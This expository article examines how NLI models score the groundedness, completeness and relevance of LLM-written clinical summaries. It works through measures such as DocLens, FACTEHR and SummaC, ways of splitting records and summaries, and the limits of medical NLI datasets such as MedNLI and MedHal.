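Another possible fix is to keep the concept as a claim, "The patient has chest pain", and add the contradiction probability to the entailment probability. The sum equals 1 minus the neutral probability, so it is high if the value either confirms or contradicts the claim. "No chest pain" would then count as relevant. But "Possible chest pain overnight" neither confirms nor contradicts the claim, so it would score low although it is on topic. A model trained on photo captions might also label some unrelated statements as contradictions.

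Sometimes the LLM has to answer a question instead of summarizing a concept. A question such as "Did he have chest pain?" asserts nothing, so no answer can entail it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) met a related difficulty in *DOCLENS* when they evaluated summaries of patients' questions. An NLI model's scores agreed with GPT-4's much less for these summaries than for clinical notes and radiology reports. They suspect this was because the NLI model had been trained mainly on statements. An evaluator could rewrite the question as a statement, such as "This text states whether the patient had chest pain", but the score would again depend on the wording.

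### Measuring completeness

The second reversed use is checking for omissions. Each sentence of the note becomes a separate hypothesis, and the score is the share of sentences that the output entails.

Groundedness scores cannot detect omissions, because they only cover statements in the output. Omissions may also be more common than hallucinations. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation of software that drafts notes from recorded visits. Clinicians who reviewed nearly 13,000 generated sentences found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%.

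DocLens, the set of measures that Xie and colleagues propose, compares three texts: the input, such as a conversation between doctor and patient, the generated output, and a reference that a person wrote. An LLM first splits the output and the reference into short claims. Let $y$ be the reference, $y'$ the output, and $L_y$ and $L_{y'}$ their lists of claims. The expression $\mathbb{1}[a \Rightarrow b]$ is 1 if $a$ entails $b$ and 0 otherwise. DocLens measures:

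- **Completeness**, through claim recall, the share of reference claims that the output entails:

$$\text{claim recall} = \frac{1}{|L_y|}\sum_{l \in L_y} \mathbb{1}[y' \Rightarrow l]$$

- **Conciseness**, through claim precision, the share of output claims that the reference entails:

$$\text{claim precision} = \frac{1}{|L_{y'}|}\sum_{l \in L_{y'}} \mathbb{1}[y \Rightarrow l]$$

- **Attribution**, through the citations that the LLM attaches to its statements. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited input sentences, taken together, entail. Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation counts if the cited sentences together support the statement, and if this sentence either supports it alone or is needed for the support.

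Claim precision resembles groundedness in using generated claims as hypotheses, but its premise is the reference rather than the source. A claim that is true to the conversation still counts against the output if the reference leaves it out. Xie and colleagues intend this to penalize superfluous detail, assuming that the reference contains only important information. Attribution is closer to groundedness because its premise comes from the input. In their example, a statement cites turns 21, 22 and 23 of a conversation, but turn 23 is unrelated to the statement, so the citation of turn 23 scores 0.

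Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FACTEHR*, adapted the first two measures to cases without a human reference. They had four LLMs rewrite 2,168 clinical notes as lists of atomic facts and measured how accurate and complete the lists were. With $d$ the note, $S$ its set of sentences and $C$ the list of facts, their measures are

$$\text{fact precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{1}[d \Rightarrow c]$$

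$$\text{fact recall} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}[C \Rightarrow s]$$

$$\text{weighted fact recall} = \frac{\sum_{s \in S} w_s\, \mathbb{1}[C \Rightarrow s]}{\sum_{s \in S} w_s}$$

Fact precision is the average hard label for groundedness, applied to atomic facts. In fact recall, the whole list of facts is the premise and one note sentence at a time is the hypothesis. Each sentence $s$ has a weight $w_s$, the estimated number of facts in it. Fragments with no complete information, such as a stray unit or number, get a weight of zero.

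### One output, several scores

Suppose that the invented note ends with the unit "mg/dL", and that the software wrongly treats this as a fifth sentence. Suppose also that an LLM's summary of the note contains seven facts: the patient is 74, is a man, had pneumonia, received ceftriaxone, received vancomycin, had a creatinine of 1.8 on admission and had a creatinine of 1.1 at discharge. With ideal labels, the result for each note sentence is:

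| Note sentence | Weight | Do the seven facts entail it? |
|---|---|---|
| 74-year-old man with pneumonia. | 3 | yes |
| Denies chest pain. | 1 | no |
| Started ceftriaxone and azithromycin. | 2 | no, azithromycin is missing |
| Creatinine 1.8 on admission, 1.1 at discharge | 2 | yes |
| mg/dL. | 0 | no |

The note supports every fact except vancomycin, so fact precision is 6/7, or 0.86. Fact recall is 2/5, or 0.40. Weighted fact recall is (3 + 2) / (3 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 0) = 5/8, or about 0.63. Just excluding the stray unit would raise recall to 2/4, or 0.50. The rest of the increase comes from the weights, because the two sentences the summary covers contain more facts than the two it misses.

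Weighted recall still gives no credit for the antibiotics sentence, although the summary names one of the two drugs. If each of the note's eight facts were a separate hypothesis, recall would be 6/8, or 0.75.

For DocLens, suppose a clinician's reference summary reads "74-year-old man with pneumonia, treated with ceftriaxone and azithromycin. Creatinine 1.1 at discharge." The LLM's summary entails five of the reference's six claims, all except azithromycin, so claim recall is 5/6, or 0.83. The reference entails five of the seven facts in the LLM's summary, so claim precision is 5/7, or 0.71. The other two facts are vancomycin, which is an error, and the creatinine on admission, which is correct but absent from the reference.

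| Measure | Premise | Hypotheses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact precision | note | facts in the output | 0.86 |
| Claim precision | clinician's reference | facts in the output | 0.71 |
| Fact recall | output | note sentences | 0.40 |
| Weighted fact recall | output | note sentences, weighted | 0.63 |
| Claim recall | output | claims in the reference | 0.83 |

The completeness of this summary thus ranges from 0.40 to 0.83, depending on what it should have contained. Munnangi and colleagues evaluated lists that were supposed to preserve the whole note, so every missing fact was a fault. Recall against the full note is less suitable for summaries because it penalizes brevity and gives a perfect score to a copy of the whole note.

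A reference avoids this problem but depends on the judgment of whoever wrote it. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions from 25 LLM-written hospital course summaries. At least one of them considered 56.4% clinically meaningful, but both did for only 28.4%, about half as many. If only one of them had written the reference, some of their disagreements would have been counted as LLM errors.

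References can also contain information that the LLM never had. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, the references were therapists' notes, which also recorded what the therapists had seen, measured or read in the chart. An LLM that receives only the visit transcript cannot reproduce these details. The evaluation therefore adds a second entailment check, with the transcript as the premise and each claim from the therapist's note as the hypothesis. It reports recall separately for claims that the transcript supports, and counts only omissions of these claims as failures of the LLM.

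Another refinement is to count only the facts that matter most. Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026), in *ASCRIBE*, sort reference facts into six levels of clinical significance designed with physicians. One of their completeness measures uses all the facts, and another uses only those that affect the diagnosis, affect the treatment or belong in every record, such as drug allergies. The second measure therefore falls when the generated text omits an allergy, but not when it omits a remark about an irrelevant family illness. However, an LLM extracts the reference facts and assigns the levels, so its mistakes also affect the score.

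### What other evaluations call relevance

Some evaluations use "relevance" to mean completeness. In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026) generated notes about fictional patients and had an LLM judge rate each note from 1 to 5. They define relevance as how well a note includes all vital information from the event and the patient's details. The pipeline's "faithfulness" check also looks for missing details. Since faithfulness usually means groundedness, readers could easily misunderstand both terms.

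Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, use "relevance" to mean similarity to a clinician's answer. Their dataset, ArchEHR-QA, pairs 134 questions based on posts in a public health forum with excerpts from hospital notes. They scored LLM answers against clinicians' answers by averaging six measures of similarity in wording or meaning. The best LLM scored 33.8%. A correct answer in different words can also score low, so this does not mean that two thirds of what the LLM wrote was off topic. When they instead used the question and the most important note sentences as the reference, a simple method that copies sentences from the note scored highest, which they attribute to the measures' bias toward shared words.

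The same study also labels each note sentence as essential, supplementary or not relevant to the question, so relevance here is a property of the source, not of the generated answer.

Mehenni's thesis uses "relevance" in more than one way. It defines the relevance of a summary as the importance of its information to the reader, so a summary that suits a radiologist may be irrelevant to a nurse. For the extracted values, a later evaluation with an LLM judge gives the top score only to an answer that covers everything related to the concept, so the score reflects both whether the answer is about the concept and whether it is complete.

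These definitions can lead to different verdicts on the same output, such as "No chest pain" for the invented patient:

| Meaning of relevance | Compared with | Verdict on "No chest pain" |
|---|---|---|
| Aboutness | the concept "chest pain" | relevant |
| Coverage of vital information | the whole note | poor, since the pneumonia and its treatment are missing |
| Similarity to a clinician's answer | that answer | depends partly on the wording |
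| Importance to the reader | what the reader needs | depends on the reader |

Readers should therefore check which texts the evaluator compared before using a published relevance score. Zephyr's score of 0.88, for example, does not show that its output covers most of the vital information, because the evaluator's input did not include the notes.

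## How are long records and long summaries divided before scoring?

An NLI model can process the four-sentence invented note in one pass, but the record of a real hospital stay is usually far too long for that. Many encoders, including the widely used RoBERTa, accept at most 512 tokens, which the premise and hypothesis have to share. An average MIMIC-III note, at about 320 tokens, fits within that limit. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023), clinicians checked machine-written summaries of 29 hospital stays. The average stay had 24 notes totaling 11,700 tokens, so a 512-token window covers less than 5% of it.

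The simplest workaround is truncation, in which the software keeps the start of the record and drops the rest. Suppose it cuts the invented note after the antibiotics. The statement "Creatinine was 1.1 at discharge" then has no evidence in the premise, so the correct label changes from entailment to neutral. A good NLI model will therefore give this true statement a low score. If the notes are in date order, truncation mainly affects statements about the last days of the stay, including the patient's condition at discharge.

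### Scoring every pair of sentences

SummaC, the method of Laban and colleagues, avoids long premises by comparing single sentences. The simpler of its two versions works as follows:

1. The software splits the source into $M$ sentences, $D_1$ to $D_M$, and the summary into $N$ sentences, $S_1$ to $S_N$.
2. The NLI model scores every pair, with the source sentence as the premise. This gives a matrix with $M$ rows and $N$ columns.
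3. For each summary sentence, the software keeps the highest entailment score in its column.
4. The average of these maxima is the score of the summary:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{i}\; p_{\text{ent}}(D_i, S_j)$$

Take the first three sentences of the invented note and a summary with two sentences. The entailment scores are again invented for illustration.

| Source sentence | "The patient received ceftriaxone and azithromycin." | "The patient had pneumonia and received ceftriaxone." |
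|---|---|---|
| 74-year-old man with pneumonia. | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Denies chest pain. | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Started ceftriaxone and azithromycin. | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Maximum | 0.96 | 0.35 |

The summary's score is (0.96 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.655. Both sentences are faithful to the note, but the second combines facts from two source sentences, neither of which entails all of it. Laban and colleagues call this sentence fusion and acknowledge that their method may miss it.

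They also tested larger units. The table shows the simpler version's balanced accuracy on their news summaries with two NLI models, one trained only on MNLI and the other on both MNLI and VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset.

| Source unit | Summary unit | MNLI | MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole article | whole summary | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| whole article | sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| paragraph | sentence | 65.2% | 72.6% |
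| two sentences | sentence | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| sentence | sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| sentence | whole summary | 58.7% | 68.4% |

Splitting the article helped the first model a lot but barely helped the second, so the harm from a long premise depends on the NLI model as well as the length. Splitting the source more finely than the summary hurt both models, because a single source sentence rarely supports a whole summary.

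These articles were short, though. They averaged 33 sentences in one of the test sets, while the stays in Adams and colleagues' study averaged 921. Taking the maximum is riskier with so many sentences, because one mistake by the NLI model is enough to make an invented statement look supported. If the model wrongly gives a high score to 0.1% of unrelated pairs, and these mistakes are independent, an invented statement has a 3% chance ($1 - 0.999^{33}$) of getting at least one high score against a 33-sentence article. The chance rises to 60% with 921 sentences.

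SummaC's other version depends less on a single extreme score. For each summary sentence, it counts how many source sentences score between 0 and 0.02, between 0.02 and 0.04, and so on, in 50 bins. A small layer with learned weights turns the counts into one score. With five bins instead of 50, the counts for the two columns above would be (2, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0, 0, 0). This version raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%, but a reviewer can no longer trace a low score to a particular source sentence. The weights were learned from news articles, and in a hospital record the lowest bins would hold hundreds of sentences, so the layer would probably need retraining.

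### Larger blocks

Chunking is a compromise between scoring a statement against single sentences and scoring it against the whole record. The software cuts the record into blocks that fit into the model's window, scores the statement against each block and keeps the highest score. With blocks of 450 tokens, which leave room for the hypothesis, an average record from Adams and colleagues' study makes 26 blocks. Each statement therefore takes 26 runs of the NLI model, compared with 921 for single sentences. The highest score is also picked from fewer scores, but each comes from a longer premise, which some models handle badly.

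A block can support a statement that combines neighboring sentences, such as the one about pneumonia and ceftriaxone. Overlapping blocks help when a boundary would otherwise separate those sentences. But no block contains both the admission note and a note from a week later, unless the record is very short.

### Selecting the evidence first

Source alignment chooses a few source sentences for each summary sentence and uses only those as evidence. Adams and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them:

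| Basis for the choice | Source sentences chosen | Average number |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, by gain | those that each add to the overlap with the summary sentence | 1.1 |
| Embeddings, by gain | those that match parts of the summary sentence not yet covered | 1.8 |
| Word overlap, top five | the five with the most overlap | 5.0 |
| Embeddings, top five | the five most similar in meaning | 5.0 |
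| Best section | the section of a note with the most word overlap | 13.2 |
| Shared concepts | all that mention a medical concept from the summary sentence | 15.3 |
| No selection | the whole record | 921.2 |

Word overlap takes little compute, but it would miss the link between "abnormal lfts" and "ALT and AST were elevated". Embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, can match different wordings. The concept method looks up terms in the Unified Medical Language System, a catalogue that groups medical synonyms, so it can match an abbreviation to its full form. It also returns more text, and for a statement about creatinine it could select every creatinine value from a long stay.

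Shorter selections generally brought automatic scores closer to clinicians' judgments in this study. But every selection method can miss the relevant sentence, and then, as with truncation, a supported statement gets a low score because its evidence isn't in the premise.

Retrieval works on the same principle but searches an index of the record. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) used it in *VeriFact*, a system that checks hospital summaries with an LLM judge. The search would work equally well in front of an NLI model:

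1. The software splits every note into chunks of at most 128 tokens, preferably where the topic changes.
2. It divides each chunk into sentences, or an LLM rewrites the chunk as atomic facts. A database stores each of these items as a vector, along with its date and the type of note.
3. For each statement to be checked, one search finds items with a similar meaning and another finds items with matching words. The software merges the results and removes exact duplicates.
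4. A reranker reads the statement together with each remaining item and sorts the items by relevance.
5. The top 5, 10, 25 or 50 items become the evidence, in order of relevance or of time.

Chung and colleagues' LLM judge did better with more items of evidence, up to 50, the most their hardware allowed. Adams and colleagues found a different pattern with smaller models, so the best amount of evidence probably depends on the checker.

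### When the best match misleads

All these methods can fail if the software keeps only the best match. Suppose the invented patient's two creatinine values are in separate notes, "Creatinine 1.8" on admission and "Creatinine 1.1" on the day of discharge. A discharge summary might contain either statement below. The scores are illustrative, and the last column gives the correct label when the premise contains both notes with their dates.

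| Generated statement | Score against first note | Score against last note | Maximum | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His creatinine fell during the stay. | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | entailment |
| His creatinine is now 1.8. | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.96 | contradiction |

The first statement is true, but showing a fall takes two values, and each premise contains only one. Splitting the statement can't help because it already states a single piece of information, so the premise has to include both notes.

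The second statement reports an outdated value as current. It scores high because it matches the first note, and the maximum does not reflect the newer result. Adams and colleagues warn that an alignment containing only the old value would give "a false sense of clinical correctness", and that the check needs the full chronology.

The software could also keep the highest contradiction probability, which would probably flag the second statement because of the newer value. But it might also flag the correct statement "Creatinine was 1.8 on admission", since an NLI model can misclassify a change over time as a contradiction.

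Adding dates to the premise helps only if the model uses them. When Chung and colleagues sorted the retrieved facts by time and showed the dates, their system did no better than with facts sorted by relevance. They suggest that the LLM judge was insensitive to the order and the dates. An NLI encoder trained on undated sentence pairs is unlikely to do better without further training.

Clinicians often paste parts of an earlier note into a new one, so a sentence can stay in the record long after it has stopped being true. One summary in Adams and colleagues' study contained the phrase "Rest - as per assessment", copied word for word from an earlier note. The patient was gravely ill by the time of discharge, so the clinicians marked the phrase as an error. Its entailment score would probably be close to 1, because the source contains the same words.

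A correction in a newer note doesn't remove the error from older ones. Chung and colleagues point out that their search can still retrieve the old version and treat it as true. Copies can also crowd out other evidence, since five near-identical sentences would fill a top-five selection. Removing exact duplicates helps, but it misses copies in which someone changed a word.

### Splitting the summary into atomic facts

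Evaluators can also have an LLM split the summary into atomic facts and score each one separately. In the SummaC example, "The patient had pneumonia and received ceftriaxone" would become two facts. Each fact is supported by a single source sentence, so both should get high scores.

Splitting also locates errors more precisely, but it changes the groundedness score. Take the sentence "A 74-year-old man with pneumonia received ceftriaxone and vancomycin". The note supports all of it except vancomycin. With ideal hard labels, the score depends on how finely the LLM splits the sentence:

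| Splitting | Facts | Supported | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Coarse | he is a 74-year-old man with pneumonia; he received ceftriaxone; he received vancomycin | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Fine | he is 74; he is a man; he had pneumonia; he received ceftriaxone; he received vancomycin | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |

The text and its one error are the same in each row. If evaluators split one LLM's summaries coarsely and another's finely, the second LLM could look better grounded for this reason alone. Reporting the number of unsupported facts next to the average helps, since that number is 1 in both splittings. But a fine splitting can also divide one error into several unsupported facts, such as an invented drug and its invented dose.

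In practice, LLMs differ a lot in how they split clinical text. The 2,168 notes in the August 2025 version of FACTEHR, the dataset of Munnangi and colleagues, come from three hospital systems, in Boston, San Francisco and Palo Alto. They are of four types: procedure notes, nursing notes, progress notes and discharge summaries. Measuring fact precision and fact recall for four LLMs took 987,266 entailment pairs, about half for each measure. The average number of facts per sentence varied by LLM and type of note:

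| LLM | Procedure notes | Nursing notes | Progress notes | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.45 | 2.37 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| o1-mini | 1.45 | 2.42 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 1.12 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.89 | 1.58 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

For discharge summaries, o1-mini wrote 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as Llama3-8B. Part of this gap is due to omissions rather than coarser splitting, since Llama3-8B produced facts for only about 20% of the sentences in progress notes and discharge summaries. Experts who reviewed a small sample found only one of 20 decompositions complete. All four LLMs date from 2024, and newer ones may well omit less.

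If the LLM that splits the summary drops a sentence containing an invented drug, the NLI model can't check it, and the summary's groundedness score goes up. Splitting can also introduce new errors. In the expert review, 100% of GPT-4o's facts were correct, but only 45% of Llama3-8B's were.

### Sentences that cannot be checked

Some sentences must be rewritten before they can be checked. Chung and colleagues divided the hospital course sections of discharge summaries for 100 MIMIC-III patients, and LLM-written versions of them, once into sentences and once into atomic claims. An LLM and then a clinician judged whether each item was a valid proposition, a statement that can be true or false. In the human-written summaries, 19.8% of the sentences were not valid propositions, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims.

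Most of the invalid sentences were incomplete or vague, often because the software had split a list badly. Others were instructions or questions, such as "Continue antibiotics" and "Pulmonary embolism?". An NLI model can't test these, or a bare value like "1.1", because they don't make a claim. LLM-written summaries rarely had this problem, because LLMs mostly write complete sentences. The result therefore matters most for text that clinicians wrote or edited, and for source notes that the software splits for retrieval.

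A valid proposition isn't necessarily faithful to the original sentence. If an LLM turned "Pulmonary embolism?" into "The patient has a pulmonary embolism", the claim would be checkable but wrong. Chung and colleagues describe a real case in which an LLM-written summary listed several tests, such as a chest x-ray, CT scans and an echocardiogram, and then said that they showed no sign of several conditions, including orbital cellulitis. One extracted claim was that the echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis. This is nonsense, since an echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart and orbital cellulitis is an infection around the eye.

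Even so, the clinicians in this study agreed with each other more often about atomic claims than about whole sentences, which may be only partly supported. Their labels apply only to these claims and sentences. In *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, the August 2026 release of the 13,070 labelled items, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) caution that splitting the text any other way requires new labels.

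### Splitting advice to patients

Advice to patients is harder to split than a list of findings because it often depends on a condition. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "If the tests are rare or uncommon" and says that the doctors may recommend a specialist. FActScore, a splitting method developed on biographies, turned this into separate claims that the tests are rare, that the tests are uncommon and that the doctors may recommend a specialist. The first two present a supposition as fact, and the third omits the condition. Carelessly splitting a discharge instruction such as "If the fever returns, call the clinic" would likewise produce the claim that the fever returned.

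MedScore's prompt describes such errors, provides eight worked examples and shows the LLM each sentence in its context. The context lets the LLM replace a vague phrase like "this situation" with what it refers to. Huang and colleagues compared three methods on 300 answers from an online forum, which doctors had written and an LLM had expanded. They also checked by hand every claim from three of the answers:

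| Method | Claims per answer | Valid claims in the three checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.60 | 14 of 75 (18.7%) |
| MedScore | 13.62 | 28 of 39 (71.8%) |
| VeriScore | 3.87 | 9 of 10 (90%) |

VeriScore extracts only claims that it classifies as verifiable. It had the highest share of valid claims but found few of them, and it returned no claims for 14.67% of the answers. MedScore found the most valid claims, twice as many as FActScore and three times as many as VeriScore. Three answers are too few for precise percentages, but the differences are large. About a quarter of FActScore's claims were redundant, so one statement could count several times in the average. Huang and colleagues report in the July 2026 version of their paper that the final factuality score varies substantially with the splitting method, the reference texts and the LLM.

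## Does training on medical text make the NLI model a better checker?

Training on medical text has improved the scores of many NLI models on medical NLI tests. There is much less evidence that it helps them check what an LLM wrote about a patient. The tests consist mostly of sentences that physicians wrote for them, and the few results on human-annotated errors are mixed.

### Where models stumble on notes

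The NLI model that Mehenni and Zouaq used had no medical training, but clinical notes are full of abbreviations and fragments, and their authors assume a medically trained reader. Romanov and Shivade list pairs that most of their models got wrong, including these four (the last premise is abridged):

| Difficulty | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | No CP or fevers. | Patient has no angina | entailment | neutral |
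| Fragment | WBC 12, Hct 41. | WBC slightly elevated | entailment | contradiction |
| Drug class | Received GI cocktail for h/o GERD, esophageal spasm | Received a proton pump inhibitor | neutral | entailment |
| Medical knowledge | EKG showed T-wave depression in V3-5 | Patient has a normal EKG | contradiction | neutral |

"CP" is chest pain, and angina is chest pain that comes from the heart. A white blood cell count (WBC) of 12 is slightly above the usual range, but the premise has no verb and gives no range. A "GI cocktail" is a heartburn mixture, usually based on an antacid. Proton pump inhibitors are a different class of drug that also treats heartburn. T-wave depression is an abnormality on an electrocardiogram.

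The first two mistakes would give a supported statement a low groundedness score, and the third would give an unsupported one a high score. The fourth would do little harm, because neutral and contradiction both mean a low entailment score. All these models had been trained on MedNLI, so medical training doesn't remove such mistakes.

### How physicians wrote MedNLI

Romanov and Shivade drew random sentences from the past-medical-history sections of MIMIC-III notes to use as premises. Following the SNLI procedure, a physician wrote one true, one possibly true and one false hypothesis for each premise, using only the premise, medical knowledge and common sense. The instructions included the example of a patient with type 2 diabetes. The true hypothesis was that the patient has a chronic condition, the possibly true one was that the patient has hypertension, and the false one was that the patient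 has normal insulin levels without medication.

Four clinicians produced 14,049 pairs from 4,683 premises in six weeks. Each pair in the final dataset has only the label its author intended. In a pilot, a second clinician labelled the first one's pairs, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.78. Most of their disagreements, and most of the models' errors, were over whether a statement was definitely true (entailment) or only possibly true (neutral). A groundedness score depends on this distinction, because an invented but plausible diagnosis is neutral.

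Checking an LLM's summary differs from MedNLI in several ways. MedNLI premises average 20 tokens and hypotheses 5.8, so the model doesn't have to search for the evidence, whereas a checker has to find it in a long record. Most of the false statements the physicians deliberately wrote for MedNLI are false as a whole, but an LLM is more likely to get one drug or date wrong in a long, otherwise correct sentence. Because each premise comes from one sentence, MedNLI barely tests whether a model can tell an old value from a current one.

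### What medical training adds on MedNLI

In 2018, training on medical examples improved accuracy substantially. InferSent, one of the neural networks that Romanov and Shivade tested, reached 73.5% accuracy after training on MedNLI. It reached 49.3% after training only on SNLI's photo captions, while guessing would give about 33%. Across three networks and six general training sets, training without MedNLI lowered accuracy by 21 to 29 points. Training on general pairs before MedNLI was at most 2.4 points better than training on MedNLI alone. Word vectors learned partly from unlabeled MIMIC-III notes raised accuracy by as much as 3.1 points.

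Recent LLMs do well without this training. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, includes some MedNLI pairs (about 150, judging by the steps between scores). With no examples in the prompt, Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 both got 91.3% of the English pairs right. But MedNLI has been available to researchers since 2018, so the training data of some LLMs may include parts of it.

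The benchmark can also be used to compare two general LLMs with medical LLMs built on them. BioNLI is a similar dataset of biomedical research text.

| LLM | Type | MedNLI accuracy | BioNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | general | 88.7% | 66.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | medical | 82.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | general | 86.7% | 75.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | medical | 88.0% | 66.7% |

The medical version did worse in three of the four comparisons. With so few pairs, a difference of seven points is about ten answers, so no single comparison is conclusive, but together they show no sign of a benefit. The developers of these LLMs adapted them to medicine in general, not to entailment. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), Bio-Medical-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model adapted in the same general way, scored 57.9 on the English version of MedNLI and GPT-4.1 scored 87.6, although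 much of that gap is probably due to size.

### Labels that can be guessed without the premise

A high score on MedNLI can also come from clues in the hypothesis. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises needed to determine whether they followed. Its micro-F1, which equals accuracy here, was still 62.6 on the test set, compared with 33.3 for always choosing the same label. It correctly labeled 73% of the contradictions, 61% of the neutral hypotheses and 54% of the entailed ones.

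Herlihy and Rudinger then separated the easy pairs from the difficult ones. Their algorithm repeatedly trained 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the data and set aside the pairs that these usually labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone. On the difficult test pairs, the original classifier's score fell to about 40, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 37. Some of this fall is expected, because the algorithm removes pairs that such classifiers usually get right. But the difficult subset is a better test of whether a model uses the premise.

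The clues come from three habits of the physicians. When asked for a true statement, they often replaced a specific term with a more general one. For a possible statement, they often named a likely cause of the patient's condition. For a false one, they often wrote that everything was fine. The table shows how often pairs that fit each pattern had the expected label. Herlihy and Rudinger did not test the inference about groundedness scores in the last column.

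| Habit | Example | Pairs with the expected label | Likely effect on a groundedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More general terms | clindamycin becomes "antibiotic" | 45.2% entailment | vague inventions score too high |
| Probable causes | altered mental status is put down to a drug overdose | 57.8% neutral | documented causes score too low |
| "Everything is fine" | the heart rhythm is normal | 83.8% contradiction | correct normal findings score too low |

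The third habit is probably the most troublesome, because summaries contain many normal findings. For example, the invented note gives a creatinine of 1.1, which is within the usual range for a man, so it supports the statement "Creatinine was normal at discharge". Suppose a model without the shortcut returns logits of 2.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, which gives an entailment score of 0.74. If the word "normal" adds 2.5 to the contradiction logit whatever the premise contains, the score drops to 0.35, and the correct statement falls below a threshold of 0.5.

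General training data has the same weakness. Romanov and Shivade report that a classifier given only the hypotheses scored 67.0 on SNLI, 61.9 on MedNLI and 53.9 on MNLI. Fine-tuning an MNLI model on MedNLI could therefore teach it both medical vocabulary and stronger shortcuts. An evaluator can check for these shortcuts by scoring the same statements against an empty premise. If "normal" findings still get a high contradiction probability, the model is reacting to the wording.

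### Radiology reports and clinical trials

Other datasets cover types of text that MedNLI does not. RadNLI consists of sentence pairs from radiology reports, and the task in NLI4CT is to decide whether a statement follows from a clinical trial report.

*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) included 500 NLI4CT items in a test of four models that return a probability for each possible answer without generating text. Without any training on the task, the models had an AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen supported statement scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one) between 0.86 and 0.92. This shows that general models can rank statements about trials well, but it doesn't show whether they would give a reworded statement the same score.

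Yang and colleagues also mention evidence in favor of medical training. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the records of 3.6 million patients from one health system reportedly beat open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 13 of 14 tasks. The test patients came from the same health system, so part of the advantage may come from training on similar records.

### Turning four tasks into one

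Medical NLI datasets are small because physicians' time is expensive. In *MedHal*, Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues (2025) instead converted existing medical datasets into 828,974 statements, each labelled factual or not. Most come with a context to check them against.

| Original task | Factual statement | Non-factual statement |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | an LLM joins the question and its correct answer into a sentence | the same, with a wrong answer |
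| Information extraction | a value from the patient's note, such as an age of 10 | the same kind of value from another patient's note, such as an age of 16 |
| NLI | an entailed hypothesis from MedNLI | a contradicted hypothesis from MedNLI |
| Summarization | the original summary | the summary after an LLM has falsified one sentence, for example by changing "high-frequency" to "low-frequency" |

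Two doctoral students in medical fields checked 400 of the statements. One judged 86.3% of the labels correct and the other 96.3%. Some of the doubtful statements were true at one point in a patient's illness but not at the time they implied.

Even with correct labels, the dataset is not a close match for groundedness. Lamarche and colleagues dropped MedNLI's neutral pairs, and the false statements from extraction and summarization contradict their context. These examples therefore include many swapped or reversed facts but few plausible additions, such as the invented diabetes in the earlier example. The question-answering statements, about a third of the dataset, often have no context, so they train the model to judge whether a statement is medically true rather than whether the context supports it.

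The filtering may also have made the errors too easy to detect. Llama-3.3-70B generated the statements and then judged them, and only those on which its verdict matched the label were kept. This removes mislabelled examples, but also correctly labelled ones that are hard for a strong LLM to judge.

### Better on MedNLI, mixed on human annotations

Mehenni's thesis compares models before and after fine-tuning on MedNLI or on an earlier version of MedHal. The scores below are F1 scores on the MedNLI test set, excluding neutral pairs. HallOumi is an LLM its developers had already trained to verify claims, and OpenBioLLM is a medical LLM.

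| Model | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on MedNLI | Fine-tuned on MedHal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| HallOumi-8B | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Before fine-tuning, three of the models did no better than the 0.67 they would have scored by calling every statement factual. MedHal's extra tasks helped the smallest model a great deal but barely helped the larger ones. However, the test has no neutral pairs, so it only measures whether a model can tell support from contradiction, which is the easier part of checking.

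The thesis also tests the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 210 LLM-written summaries in which medical students had marked any errors. Its F1 for finding summaries with errors was 0.79, the highest of the six models compared. But 152 of the summaries (72%) contained an error, so flagging every summary would have given an F1 of 0.84. The model's precision was 0.73, so a summary it flagged was barely more likely to contain an error than one chosen at random.

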